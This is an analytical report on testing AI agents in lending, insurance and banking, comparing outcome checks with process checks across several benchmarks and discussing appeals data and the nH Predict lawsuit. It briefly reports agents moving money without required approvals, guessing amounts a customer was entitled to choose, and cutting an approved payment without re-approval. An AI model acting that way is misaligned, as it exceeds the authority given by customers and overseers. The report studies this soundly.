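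A misjudged rule is a fairly weak warning sign that the decision is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol decided 80% of claims correctly, but in 60% of those correct decisions it had misjudged at least one rule. Its decisions were wrong 24% of the time when it had misjudged a rule and 14% of the time when it had judged every rule correctly. The other models are similar.

There are two likely reasons for the weak link. Many rule errors don't affect the result, as with the overlooked waiting period. The researchers also ask about the rules, the modules and the payout in separate requests, so a model's answer about a rule isn't necessarily a step it took to reach its decision. The benchmark measures whether a model's answers about a claim are consistent and correct, which is slightly different from observing its reasoning.

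Errors at the module level are more serious. GPT-5.6 Sol was right about eligibility in 93% of claims and about coverage and exclusions in 92%, but about the event and its cause in only 73%. When it got the event and its cause wrong, 42% of its payout decisions were wrong, compared with 12% in the other claims. Errors about eligibility were rarer, but 63% of the claims that had one also had a wrong decision. A tester with limited time would learn more from checking the three modules than from checking all 23 rules. One rule is still worth checking, because GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged it in 44% of property claims. That rule is whether an expense falls under an exclusion, as the new dishwasher did in the earlier claim.

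#### What happens when a fact changes

Comparing each variant with its base case gives 3,405 pairs. When a changed fact reversed the correct answer, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in both versions for 84% of rules and 68% of modules. The six models missed between 29% and 40% of the changes they should have made to modules in the variants, even when they had judged those modules correctly in the base case.

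Correct rule judgements didn't guarantee correct payments either. In pairs where a model had judged every changed rule correctly in both versions and got the base payment right, the models still got 9% to 19% of the variant payments wrong. An insurer's system can therefore apply the right rule to a new fact and still pay the wrong amount.

Models also got payments right while misjudging modules. In some pairs, the answer to a module changes between the two versions but the correct payment stays the same. Since the insurer pays only if all three modules pass, it must owe nothing in either version of such a pair. When a model got both payments right in these pairs, it often misjudged a module whose answer had changed. The share ranged from 27% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (37 of 135 pairs) to 68% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (100 of 147).

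These are small, specially selected groups, so the rates don't apply to claims in general. But they are the cases in which the system correctly refuses to pay and gives the customer wrong or incomplete reasons, an error that an outcome test misses. A claimant who is told about only one of two obstacles may spend weeks removing it and then be refused again.

*InsLogicBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the letter itself, because the model has to write its own explanation. It has 2,621 questions based on 110 Chinese insurance policies. For each one, the model must find the relevant clauses, explain how they apply, and approve or deny the claim. The correct explanation follows from the structure of the policy, in which an exclusion defeats coverage unless an exception to that exclusion applies. The eight models tested often reached the right decision without a precise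 justification, and had particular trouble with exceptions and with conditions that the claimant hadn't met. This fits the pattern in InsClaimBench, but here the pattern can't be explained by separate requests.

### Steps that matter in themselves

So far, the argument for checking reasons has been that bad reasons lead to bad decisions or bad letters. Some steps matter even when they affect neither the decision nor the letter. For example, a lender needs an applicant's consent before it pulls a credit report, whatever the report contains.

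*LOAB* (shubh-chat, 2026) tests whether agents follow steps like this one. It simulates a fictional Australian mortgage lender, where several agents act as bank staff and consult mock versions of outside services. A run passes only if both the outcome and the process are correct. It fails if the agents skip an identity check or approve a loan without looking up the policy.

Two frontier models attempted three mortgage tasks four times each, or 12 runs per model, and the test scored each run on five components. One model reached the right outcome in 8 runs and the other in 9. One model passed 3 runs in full and the other passed 5. Together, the models reached the right outcome in 17 of 24 runs (71%) but passed only 8 in full (33%), so about half of the right outcomes came with a process failure.

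LOAB has only three tasks, so if both models always missed one requirement in one task, that alone would fail 8 of the 24 runs. shubh-chat called LOAB an early attempt, and it is best read as a demonstration that the gap exists, not as an estimate of its size. The accompanying argument that regulators don't care whether a lender got the right answer goes too far, because a lender that follows every step and then wrongly refuses an applicant still has a problem.

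*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tests newer models on more tasks. Four models (Grok 4.7, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) each attempted 50 tasks at two simulated banks, eight times per task. On the 25 tasks without a simulated colleague, the agent's main decision was correct in 574 of 800 runs. In 173 of those 574 runs (30%), the agent then failed to carry out the required actions. A test that checked only the decision would have counted all 173 as successes.

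In one task, an agent can reach the right result and still fail. A business customer has sold a truck, and $10,105.91 is left after the bank settles the truck loan and some interest. The customer wants to keep some of it for payroll and put the rest towards a credit line, but hasn't given an amount. The correct split is $6,000 and $4,105.91. An agent that asks the customer and then posts those amounts passes, but one that guesses $6,000 fails even though the accounts end up identical, because the customer had the right to decide how to divide the money.

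The same applies to approvals. In nine tasks that Rupawalla audited, the agents moved money in 255 runs, and 41 of these (16%) broke an approval requirement. In 31 of the 41, the agent had no approval at all. Grok 4.7 had no such failures in 67 runs, so not every current model does this.

### CXBench and where its rules come from

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap between outcome and process. Seven models each handled 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking and insurance. Of the 840 runs, 582 (69%) had the right outcome, but only 116 (14%) also passed the process checks. In banking, 132 of 140 runs (94%) had the right outcome and 8 (6%) also passed the process checks. In insurance, the figures were 113 and 25.

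In one banking task, a cash machine has given a customer $60 but debited $100, and the agent has to file a dispute over the right transaction. If the bank wants the customer to confirm the complaint in writing, Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, requires it to tell them so and give an address when they report the error. An agent that files the dispute correctly but leaves this out has failed the customer, and the bank's records of the dispute won't show it.

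The process score also changes which model looks best. DeepSeek V4 Flash beat GPT-5.4 on outcomes, by 77.5% to 64.2%, but GPT-5.4 passed on both counts more often, by 20.8% to 13.3%. (Most differences between pairs of models in this test were small enough to be due to chance.)

It would be wrong, though, to say that agents broke the law in 124 of 132 successful banking runs. Yu and colleagues took 55 obligations from published regulations and merged them into 53 rules, but the checks in the benchmark have several origins:

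| Check | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Tell the customer that written confirmation is necessary, and where to send it | Regulation E |
| Do this before asking the customer to confirm the draft dispute | The researchers' choice of a point they could observe |
| Read the policy summary before checking whether someone may report a claim | The workflow of an institution; the regulations cited don't prescribe it |
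| Don't submit the form directly | A safeguard built into the benchmark |

Agents broke the rule about the policy summary in 47 of the 466 runs that had the right outcome but failed on process. Some of those 47 runs also failed for other reasons. The timing check on the written confirmation may instead be too lenient, because an agent can pass it by mentioning the requirement later than Regulation E allows.

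Three senior software engineers reviewed how each rule had been turned into something a program could test, and people from industry commented on the workflows. No lawyer independently validated the result, and Yu and colleagues state that a pass or fail doesn't establish legal compliance. A single failed finding fails the whole run, even if the grader (a language model that scores the conversation) rates it minor.

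The low scores don't seem to come from an overly harsh grader. An expert reviewed 120 runs by one model and agreed with 83 of the grader's 87 failures but rejected 10 of its 33 passes, so the expert would have passed even fewer runs than the grader did. However, the expert was another software engineer, and the researchers had used the same runs to refine the grader. The comparison is evidence that the grader applies the benchmark's rules as intended, but it doesn't show whether those rules are right.

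### Does checking the steps penalise harmless differences?

The usual objection is that competent reviewers work through a file in different orders, so a test that accepts only one order will count harmless differences as mistakes.

In a separate experiment, CXBench let GPT-5.4 submit forms itself, which the benchmark normally prevents, but kept the checks that forbid this. Only 1 of 120 runs (0.8%) passed on both outcome and process. Rescoring the same runs without the checks on how the agent submitted the form raised this to 22 (18.3%). Of the 81 runs with the right outcome, 59 still failed other process checks.

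A case in Bank-World is harder to judge. GPT-6.1 Sol got approval to pay off the truck loan with $33,973.81, but in five runs it paid $33,953.34, which was the correct balance. Those runs scored zero because it paid $20.47 less than the approved amount without getting a new approval. Some banks would insist on an exact match, since an agent allowed to reduce approved payments might later reduce the wrong one. Others would consider this a sensible correction. The test can't settle which view is right, because that depends on how much authority the bank meant to give the agent.

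Outcome tests can penalise harmless differences too. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) rechecked runs by GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 on a well-known test of airline and shopping agents. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes, depending on the model and the field, included a violation such as misstating a policy. But the test's task definitions also left out some legitimate routes, so evaluators who switch from checking steps to checking outcomes still have to decide what counts as acceptable.

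The objection is strongest against tests that prescribe a sequence of steps, and much weaker against tests that require particular things to be true by the end. For the $20,000 loan, a tester could require the agent to use $5,200 as the income, compare a correct ratio with the 40% limit, and give that as a reason in the letter. The agent could meet these requirements whichever document it opened first. Similarly, when a customer was owed $204, Rupawalla's grading accepted either one credit of $204 or two of $121 and $83. The developer also wrote deliberately good and bad attempts to check that the grading distinguished between them.

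Testers should also say where each required step comes from. A run should fail outright if it omits a consent the law requires, or gives a false reason where the law requires a true one. A step required only by one institution's own preference should be scored separately. If CXBench reported its banking runs this way, a lender could see how many of the 124 failures would concern a regulator.

### What would settle the disagreement

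Skipping a step that the law or the customer's authority requires is wrong whatever follows, so no further evidence is needed to justify checking it. Other steps are worth checking only if failures in them predict wrong decisions later. If they don't, the checks cost money and give no warning.

The comparison has to use files that the system decided correctly. A wrong decision already predicts further wrong decisions, as MortarBench's repeated errors showed, and a tester can see it without looking at the steps. Suppose a system decides 200 base files correctly, and a review finds sound steps in 120 of them and a process failure in 80. The tester then changes one fact in each file and runs the system again:

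| Steps in the base file | Files | Wrong decisions after the change | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| Process failure | 80 | 24 | 30% |

With results like these, the step check would be well worth having, because two-thirds of the later errors came from the 40% of files it flagged. If flagged and unflagged files had similar error rates, such as 10% and 11%, the lender could drop the check and spend the money on more test files.

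InsClaimBench provides half of this comparison. In pairs where the model had judged the changed rules correctly, 9% to 19% of the variant payments were wrong. The comparison also needs the same rate for pairs where the base payment was right but the model had misjudged one of those rules. The researchers have the answers needed to calculate it.

Such a comparison would still have a weakness, because difficult files tend to produce both bad steps and bad decisions. A tester can reduce this problem by comparing files of the same type and difficulty, but it is better to change the steps and see what happens to the decisions. *AgentLTL* (2026) did this by fine-tuning on formal rules about procedure, which raised both compliance and accuracy, including on types of task the training hadn't covered. This somewhat supports the view that good steps lead to good decisions, although the training may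 have improved the two separately.

Another experiment takes less work because it requires no training. The tester takes claims that a system decided wrongly after misjudging the cause of the loss, gives the system the correct cause, and runs the claims again. As a control, the tester also reruns the same claims without the correction, since some decisions will change by chance. If the system gets many more decisions right with the correction than without it, misjudging the cause led to those errors, and a check on that step would have caught them.

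## The third view: judge decisions by experts and by what happens afterwards

Both of the earlier standards assume the written policy is right, but it can be wrong. The rule that excludes five months of freelance income from the $20,000 application is a rough safeguard against unstable earnings. If the client contract in the file runs for another three years, an experienced underwriter might count that income and lend. If the applicant then repaid every instalment, it would be hard to call "deny" the right answer. A system that applies a bad rule perfectly scores 100% against the policy, so testing against the policy can't show that the rule is bad.

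A policy can also leave the decision to someone's judgment. Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs daily skilled care that "as a practical matter" only such a facility can provide. (UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) quotes this condition from the statute, in a lawsuit discussed below.) Someone has to judge whether an 84-year-old with a broken hip meets this condition, because no number in the file settles it. The obvious way to test software that makes this judgment is to check whether skilled clinicians agree with it.

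Lenders also write policies to get their money back, and insurers write them to reach decisions that survive an appeal. On this view, a test should measure repayment and appeal outcomes directly.

### How much experts disagree

Experts are an awkward standard because they differ from one another more than their employers suppose. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, collects the evidence. Its insurance example comes from a large insurer where Kahneman, a psychologist, was consulting. In Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, he describes giving many underwriters the same highly realistic cases and having each put a dollar value on every case. The insurer's claims adjusters did a similar exercise with identical claims.

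Disagreement here is the difference between two people's figures, divided by the average of the two. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the median difference as 55% for the underwriters' prices and 43% for the adjusters' payouts. The insurer's executives had expected about 10%, which was also the median guess of 828 senior executives in various industries.

If two adjusters' payments on the dishwasher claim average $6,800, a 10% difference means one pays $6,460 and the other $7,140. With a 43% difference, one pays $5,338 and the other $8,262.

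These results come from one insurer and concern amounts. Two adjusters who differ by 43% may still agree that the insurer owes something. Setting a price also takes much more judgement than checking a ratio against a 40% limit, so gaps this large are unlikely on files where the policy determines the answer. But they are most likely where the policy doesn't give an answer, which is also where the case for using experts is strongest.

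People also disagree with themselves. A McKinsey Quarterly interview about the same research mentions people who see the same problem twice, don't recognise it, and answer differently. A tester can check for this by slipping a few repeated files into an expert's pile.

### What a match with one expert means

Suppose every file has a right answer, approve or deny, and each expert finds it 85% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time.

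If the tester uses one of these experts as the standard, a system that decides every file correctly will score only 85%, because the expert is wrong on the rest. A system that imitates the expert can score higher while making more mistakes. If it matches the expert on 95% of the files the expert gets right and 95% of those the expert gets wrong, it scores 95% but is correct on only 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 81.5% of files. Using kappa instead of percent agreement would not correct for the expert's mistakes.

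A tester can estimate this ceiling by having two experts decide the same files without conferring. If they agree on a share A of the files, and the assumptions above hold, each is right on a share

q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

so agreement of 74.5% implies that each is right 85% of the time. Using the majority decision of three such experts would raise the ceiling to 93.9%. The weak point is independence. Underwriters who trained in the same office tend to make the same mistakes, which raises their agreement and makes them look more accurate than they are. Adding a third colleague from that office won't fix it.

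### Whose judgement should the system match?

Some disagreement between experts isn't error at all. A cautious underwriter and a bold one can read a file equally well and still decide differently, because they accept different amounts of risk. Work on "decision-maker alignment" therefore tries to match a system to a particular person. (This is a special case of decision alignment, in which the stated standard is one person's choices.)

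Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, tried this with three invented decision-makers, whose risk tolerance was 0, 0.5 and 1. The system had to choose one of four health plans for someone, given details such as family and medical history. The researchers gave it each of 1,000 scenarios once for each decision-maker.

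The researchers compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 with an older kind of AI that looked for similar past cases among 5,000 training examples. For each choice, the language models answered five times with a prompt describing the intended decision-maker and five times with prompts describing the other two. The first set of answers counted as votes for a plan and the second set as votes against it.

Overall, the older system and GPT-4 both matched the intended choice 89.2% of the time and GPT-5 89.5%, a difference of about nine answers out of 3,000. The language models were nearly perfect for the two extreme decision-makers and clearly worse for the moderate one. If GPT-5 had made no mistakes on the extremes, its overall score would imply 68.5% on the moderate one (3 × 89.5 − 200). The older system was steadier on the moderate one. Mainali and colleagues suggest that moderate risk tolerance is hard to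 describe in words without borrowing from the descriptions of the extremes.

Most lenders would presumably place themselves somewhere in that middle, so the result is a warning against telling an agent to be "moderately cautious" and assuming that it will act as intended. The warning is only mild because both models are now old and choosing a plan is different from deciding a claim. The reference choices also came from a small neural network's risk ratings of the options, not from real people. That network was fitted to labels in an earlier artificial dataset.

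### Underwriters and software on the same loans

When experts and software disagree, one way to choose between them is to see whose decisions turn out better. Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from US lenders, did this long before language models, using loans it had already bought (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002, *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*). Its underwriters reviewed the files by hand, and its automated underwriting software, Loan Prospector, rated the same loans.

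The underwriters would have accepted about half of the loans, and the software nearly nine in ten. The software also predicted default more accurately, so lax standards alone don't explain its higher approval rate. A system that copied the underwriters perfectly would have rejected many borrowers who repaid, so matching their decisions would have been the wrong target here.

The three researchers worked for Freddie Mac, which had an interest in the software's success. Loan Prospector was also a statistical system working from structured data, so we can learn little from its record about agents that read documents. The study's design is still useful because lenders had already made every one of these loans, so repayment records existed even for those that the underwriters would have refused. A lender studying its own applications rarely has repayment records for the ones it refused.

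### Repayment and the applicants who never got a loan

A refused applicant has no repayment record with the lender. Past decisions therefore determine which cases have a known outcome. This is called the selective labels problem.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 700, and 35 of those borrowers (5%) default. If the lender had also approved the other 300, anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted. The default rate for all 1,000 applicants would therefore have been between 35 / 1,000 = 3.5% and 335 / 1,000 = 33.5%.

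Collecting more of the same data doesn't narrow this range. With 100,000 applications in the same proportions, the lender would have 70,000 approvals, 3,500 defaults and 30,000 refusals, and the range would still be 3.5% to 33.5%. The lender could estimate the 5% default rate among approved applicants more precisely, but it still wouldn't know how many of the people it refused would have defaulted. If a new agent would approve 60 of the original 300 refused applicants, the records can't show whether those 60 approvals are its best decisions or its worst.

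#### What reject inference assumes

Reject inference means estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid their loans. A simple version sorts applicants into bands by credit score and assumes that the refused applicants in each band would have defaulted at the same rate as the approved ones. If a lender approved 200 people with scores between 660 and 680 and refused 100, and 16 of the approved people defaulted (8%), the method estimates that 8 of the refused people would have defaulted.

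This works only if refused and approved applicants with the same recorded data are equally likely to repay. But an underwriter had some reason to refuse those 100. If the reason was a letter in the file about a coming redundancy, and the lender's database has no field for that, the true number of defaults might be 20. Some analysts multiply the default rate by a factor to allow for this. A factor of 1.5 gives 12 defaults, but analysts can't tell from the repayment records whether the factor should be 1.5 or 2.5.

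The method is even less reliable where a rule refuses everyone. If the lender has always enforced its 40% limit, it has no borrowers with a ratio of 44.6%, so any estimate for the $20,000 applicant extends a trend beyond the data. Agents add another difficulty because they read whole files and can approve people for reasons that were never recorded in the lender's database.

Credit reports show how refused applicants repaid other lenders, but they cover only those who found another lender, often on different terms. If a lender assigns applications to underwriters at random, the loans approved by lenient underwriters show how some applicants refused by strict underwriters would have repaid. This method provides no repayment data on applicants whom even the most lenient underwriter would refuse.

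The direct remedy is to lend to a few of the refused applicants, chosen at random from those close to the limit. This can be fairly cheap. With the earlier figures of $3,000 for a loss and $600 for a profit, 50 such loans with 10 defaults would cost the lender 10 × $3,000 − 40 × $600 = $6,000. The lender would get repayment data that ordinary lending can't provide. Defaults also hurt borrowers, so there is good reason to keep the trial small and near the limit.

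#### Bad luck is not a bad decision

Even a complete repayment record can't show whether a single decision was good. At those prices, lending is profitable on average whenever the chance of default is below 600 / 3,600 = 16.7%. Approving an applicant with a 10% chance of default is a good decision, even though one in ten such borrowers will default. Counting each default as a false approval would penalise the system for bad luck. Repayment records are better used to compare groups of loans, such as all those approved by each of two systems.

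Judging a decision by its outcome is also slow. The $20,000 loan runs for five years, and the lender will have replaced the model several times before it knows whether the borrower repaid the loan.

### What appeals can show

Repayment reveals only the mistakes among approvals. Appeals do the reverse, because customers contest denials and nobody appeals against getting the money.

Suppose customers appeal a share a of all denials, and reviewers reverse a share r of those. Take every reversal as proof that the denial was wrong, and every failed appeal as proof that it was right. The appealed denials then contribute ar to the share of denials that were wrong. The remaining share, 1 − a, never reached a reviewer. If w is the unknown share of those that were wrong, then

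share of denials that were wrong = ar + (1 − a)w

Since w can be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies between ar and ar + (1 − a). The width of this range is 1 − a, so it depends only on the share of people who appeal. A higher reversal rate moves the range up but doesn't narrow it.

Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits, denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. If those figures are exactly 12% and 80%, about 307,000 denials were certainly wrong (0.12 × 0.80 × 3.2 million), and another 2.8 million went unchallenged. The share of all denials that were wrong is therefore between 9.6%, if every unchallenged denial was right, and 97.6%,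 if every one was wrong.

The reversal rate on appeal may not match the error rate among unchallenged denials, because patients don't appeal at random. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the reversal rate too high an estimate for everyone else. But the sickest patients may have the strongest cases and the least energy to appeal, which would make it too low. We can't tell from the appeal figures which effect is larger.

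A reversal doesn't always prove that the first decision was wrong, either. Sometimes a doctor sends a missing record with the appeal, and the first reviewer was right to say no on the evidence then in the file. If that explained a quarter of the reversals, the lower bound would fall from 9.6% to 7.2%. Some appeals may also fail when they should have succeeded, and counting those would raise the lower bound.

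### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known error rate for an AI system in insurance comes from appeals. In November 2023, the families of two patients sued UnitedHealth Group in federal court in Minnesota over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used the tool in place of doctors to cut off care, knowing that it had a 90% error rate. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

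The complaint bases the 90% on appeals, alleging that patients win more than 90% of those they bring against claim denials. It alleges this "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things their clients believe but can't yet prove. The 0.2% comes from a study of 2021 Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance from Medicare Advantage. The table shows what these figures imply, with the 2023 Medicare Advantage figures for comparison.

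| Figures used | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible share of wrong denials | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |
| The complaint's own figures | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| The complaint's reversal rate with the 2023 appeal rate | 12% | 90% | 10.8% | 98.8% |

By the complaint's figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800. Those figures are compatible with an overall error rate of 90% or of 1%. A lower appeal rate makes the company's alleged conduct more troubling, but it also makes the reversal rate less informative about denials in general.

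Even if the 90% figure is correct, it is the share of *denials* that were wrong, not the error rate of all decisions. Suppose an insurer reviewed 10,000 stays and denied 500, 450 of them wrongly. Then 90% of its denials would be wrong, but if all its approvals were correct, its error rate across all decisions would be 4.5%. The harm to the 450 patients is the same either way, but someone comparing the figure with a benchmark's accuracy score needs to know which rate it is.

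It would not necessarily be nH Predict's error rate either. UnitedHealth Group's memorandum describes a process in which nurses and therapists may approve care, but only physicians may deny it, and they do so without relying on the tool. The company also says that staff use nH Predict to help decide when to review a stay. The tool could therefore affect the outcome without denying anything, since an earlier review allows coverage to end earlier. The complaint alleges that the company set targets to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined employees who departed from the predictions. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies this, along with the alleged error rate.

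A failed appeal doesn't show that a denial was correct either. Gene Lokken, the first plaintiff, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022, aged 91. Payerchin (2023) reports in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that UnitedHealthcare stopped covering the nursing facility that July. The family lost several appeals and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until Lokken died a year later. The formula above counts those denials as correct, but their correctness is part of what the family disputes.

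#### Where the case stands

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

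That order, from March 2026, requires the company to hand over documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict, but not its data, rules or source code. It postpones the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions at all. It also notes a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to look closely at the denials, but it doesn't show what share of them were wrong, because a rise could come from more wrong denials, fewer wrong approvals or both.

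When UnitedHealth filed its latest answer in September 2026, the court had not yet certified a class, which would allow the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of other patients. The magistrate judge had set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for requesting certification and a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). Both dates may change, because on September 1 the judge gave the plaintiffs another month for their expert evidence and told the two sides to propose other new deadlines (Elkins, 2026, *Scheduling Order*).

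The case could easily end without anyone measuring how often the denials were wrong, because the contract claims concern who made the decisions, and a physician can also make a wrong decision.

### Reviewing the denials that nobody appealed

An insurer could find the missing number w without a lawsuit by having clinicians re-decide a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

Suppose it samples 400 of the unchallenged denials from the Medicare Advantage example, and the reviewers find that 60 (15%) were wrong. The overall share of wrong denials is then 0.096 + 0.88 × 0.15 = 22.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the 15% figure runs from about 12% to 19%, which puts the overall share between about 20% and 26%. Intervals calculated this way capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Appeals alone left a range 88 points wide, and reviewing 400 files narrows that to about 6.

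The reviewers need the file as it stood on the day of the denial, without the original decision or the tool's prediction. At least two should review each file separately, given how much experts disagree. The insurer should also include some approved requests, so that reviewers can't assume every file was a denial and because appeals won't reveal false approvals.

It would help if the reviewers answered two questions about each file: what the written policy required, and what they would have decided without it. If the system departed from the policy, it needs correcting, but if it followed the policy and the reviewers would have decided differently, the policy may be at fault. The same distinction applies to the $20,000 loan. If a trial showed that applicants with ratios just above 40% nearly always repay, the lender ought to raise the limit. But an agent that had been ignoring the limit would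 still have been making unauthorised decisions.

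## Whether constructed cases and automated graders can be trusted

Most published tests of lending and claims agents use invented files, which have known answers and contain no private data. Real files have missing pages, contradictory statements and outdated documents. A system can score well on invented files without handling any of these problems.

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) makes a good case for inventing the documents. If a person reads a real fund document and records the wrong management fee as the answer, every later check compares systems with that wrong number, so nothing reveals the mistake. If a program picks the fee first and writes the document around it, the recorded answer can't come from a misreading. Privacy is another reason to invent documents. Richardson and colleagues note that insurers generally can't share real commercial applications, and that these rarely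 record the correct reasons for a decision.

The main objection to constructed cases is that they don't fully capture the missing, inconsistent or conflicting evidence in real ones, and *InsClaimBench* acknowledges this limit in its own artificial claims. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) gives some idea of the gap in another field. It compares questions a model generated from a set of documents with questions from real users about matters such as class schedules and exam deadlines. The generated questions were all answerable because they came from the documents, but nearly half of the real ones needed live information or a refusal.

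Ahuja treats a system's scores on clean documents as an upper bound on its scores on real ones. This is probably right, but it may not be, because people who construct test files also add traps to them. For example, Ahuja's name-matching task includes deliberate near-misses, such as "Ltd" for "Limited". A lender whose applications are mostly routine might therefore see better results than the test suggests.

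### Three ways to make a case

A tester can choose the correct decision and write documents to fit it, edit an existing file until it supports the desired decision, or have people label real files.

Choosing the answer first protects against misreading a number, but the tester can still get a conclusion wrong. In one of Ahuja's cases, models had to classify a client under European investment rules. The client's figures fell below every legal threshold, but the answer key treated them as meeting the thresholds. Two models lost marks for classifying the client correctly, and a third appeared perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. The error passed all the automated checks, and Ahuja found it only because the result looked implausible.

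Richardson and colleagues designed 127 of their 635 applications to end in referral because of an unrecoverable gap, and the other 508 to end in acceptance or rejection. After human review and relabelling, 163 ended in referral. So at least 36 of the 508 (7%) ended up with a different answer from the one they were designed to have.

A tester who edits a file knows exactly what differs between the two versions, but the edit may be incomplete. Suppose a tester wants a version of the $20,000 loan file that qualifies for approval under the policy, and changes the client contract so that the freelance work began 14 months ago instead of five. Counting that income would bring the debt ratio down to 38.7%. But the bank statements still show the first payment five months ago, so rule 1 still excludes the income and "deny" is still correct. The answer key now lists "approve", so a system that reads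 the file carefully and denies the loan is marked wrong.

The editing functions in MortarBench reduce this risk by updating related figures, such as total debts. Toles and colleagues also rewrote the original questions to remove ambiguity and subjective judgement. This makes the answers more certain but removes some of what makes a loan officer's job hard.

Real files are as messy as the ones a system handles in practice, but someone has to label them with the correct answers. An expert may misread a file, and experts disagree. Taking the answers from company records is cheaper, but it copies any mistakes in them. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) used about 2 million past car warranty claims to train a model to recommend repairs. In many claims, the repair description instead contained an adjuster's notes, administrative comments or an incomplete diagnosis. A model that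 reproduced those entries perfectly would often fail to name the repair.

### When a model takes a test it wrote

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the claims in InsClaimBench and was also one of the six models tested on them. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) describes how a test may favour the model that wrote it and a grader may favour its own model's answers. These biases may compound when one model does both jobs. *Silencer* (2025) finds that the bias in writing tests has several causes, so removing one of them may not be enough. In a claim file, for example, a model that uses an unusual definition of "sudden" damage could write evidence to fit that definition and later interpret the evidence the same way.

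The InsClaimBench researchers checked for this by having DeepSeek V4 Pro write the claims instead. They compared the six models' payout decisions on both versions for four types of insurance. The largest of the 24 differences was 1.09 percentage points, and all the 95% confidence intervals included zero. If GPT-5.6 Sol had an advantage on its own claims, its scores should have fallen on DeepSeek's. They changed by 0.00, +0.48, +0.77 and −0.41 points, which is no sign of favouritism. (One of the other intervals extends to 2.85 points, so the check can't rule out small effects.)

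The swap is weaker evidence about whether the cases are realistic, because both generators are language models that worked from the same rules. If all such models state the decisive facts too plainly, the scores would be too high on both versions and the difference between them would still be near zero.

#### The expert review

Four claims experts, in two pairs, decided the claims in about 10% of the case families without seeing the reference answers. On average, they matched the reference payout decision 96.79% of the time and the reference amount 96.32% of the time. The experts in one pair agreed on 91.5% of their true-or-false judgements (kappa 0.822), and those in the other pair agreed on 91.3% (kappa 0.805). Most of these judgements were about single rules.

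These figures allow a rough estimate of how many rule labels are wrong. If the two experts are independent and equally accurate, the formula given earlier implies that, with agreement of about 91.4%, each is right about 95.5% of the time. They would then match 95.5% of the rule labels if all the labels were correct. They matched 93.99%, which suggests that just under 2% of the labels are wrong.

Wrong reference answers therefore can't explain why the best model got only 80% of payout decisions right. But comparing that 80% with the experts' 97% would be unfair, because the experts had the text of the rules, while the models were asked for payout decisions without it. The review covered only about 38 of the 375 families. It is good evidence that the files support their reference answers, but the experts didn't compare the files with an insurer's real ones.

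### What 11 real applications show about past labels

Voboril's October 2026 study at Erste Bank is unusual because it used real files. In 396 checks of 11 corporate loan applications, Claude Opus 4.8 found 11 of the 13 policy exceptions already on record. A policy exception is a departure from policy that the bank may permit but must document.

In one of the two misses, the model recognised the exception but marked the rule as met because the application already disclosed it. A tester who counted recognition as enough would score the model 12 of 13. In the other, the new loan lacked covenants, which are promises by the borrower, such as keeping a financial ratio above some level. The application ended with a list of covenants from an earlier loan, and the model couldn't tell which loan they applied to. Someone inventing a loan file might never think to add an old loan's covenants.

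The model also found problems that the bank's reviewers had overlooked, including missing collateral and an incomplete section on environmental and social risk, but some of its flags were wrong. Voboril and an expert examined only selected findings, so the study can't show what share of the model's 41 exception flags and 38 non-compliance flags were correct.

If a tester had used the bank's records as the answer key, every correct flag for an exception staff had missed would have counted as false. In an invented example, a set of files contains 20 exceptions, of which staff recorded 13. A system raises 20 flags: 11 for recorded exceptions, five for exceptions staff missed, and four in error.

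| Answer key | Flags that are correct | Exceptions found |
|---|---|---|
| Staff records | 11 of 20 (55%) | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| All 20 exceptions | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

The staff records make the system look much less reliable and slightly more thorough than it is. A developer who tuned the system to match those records would train it to overlook the same things staff do.

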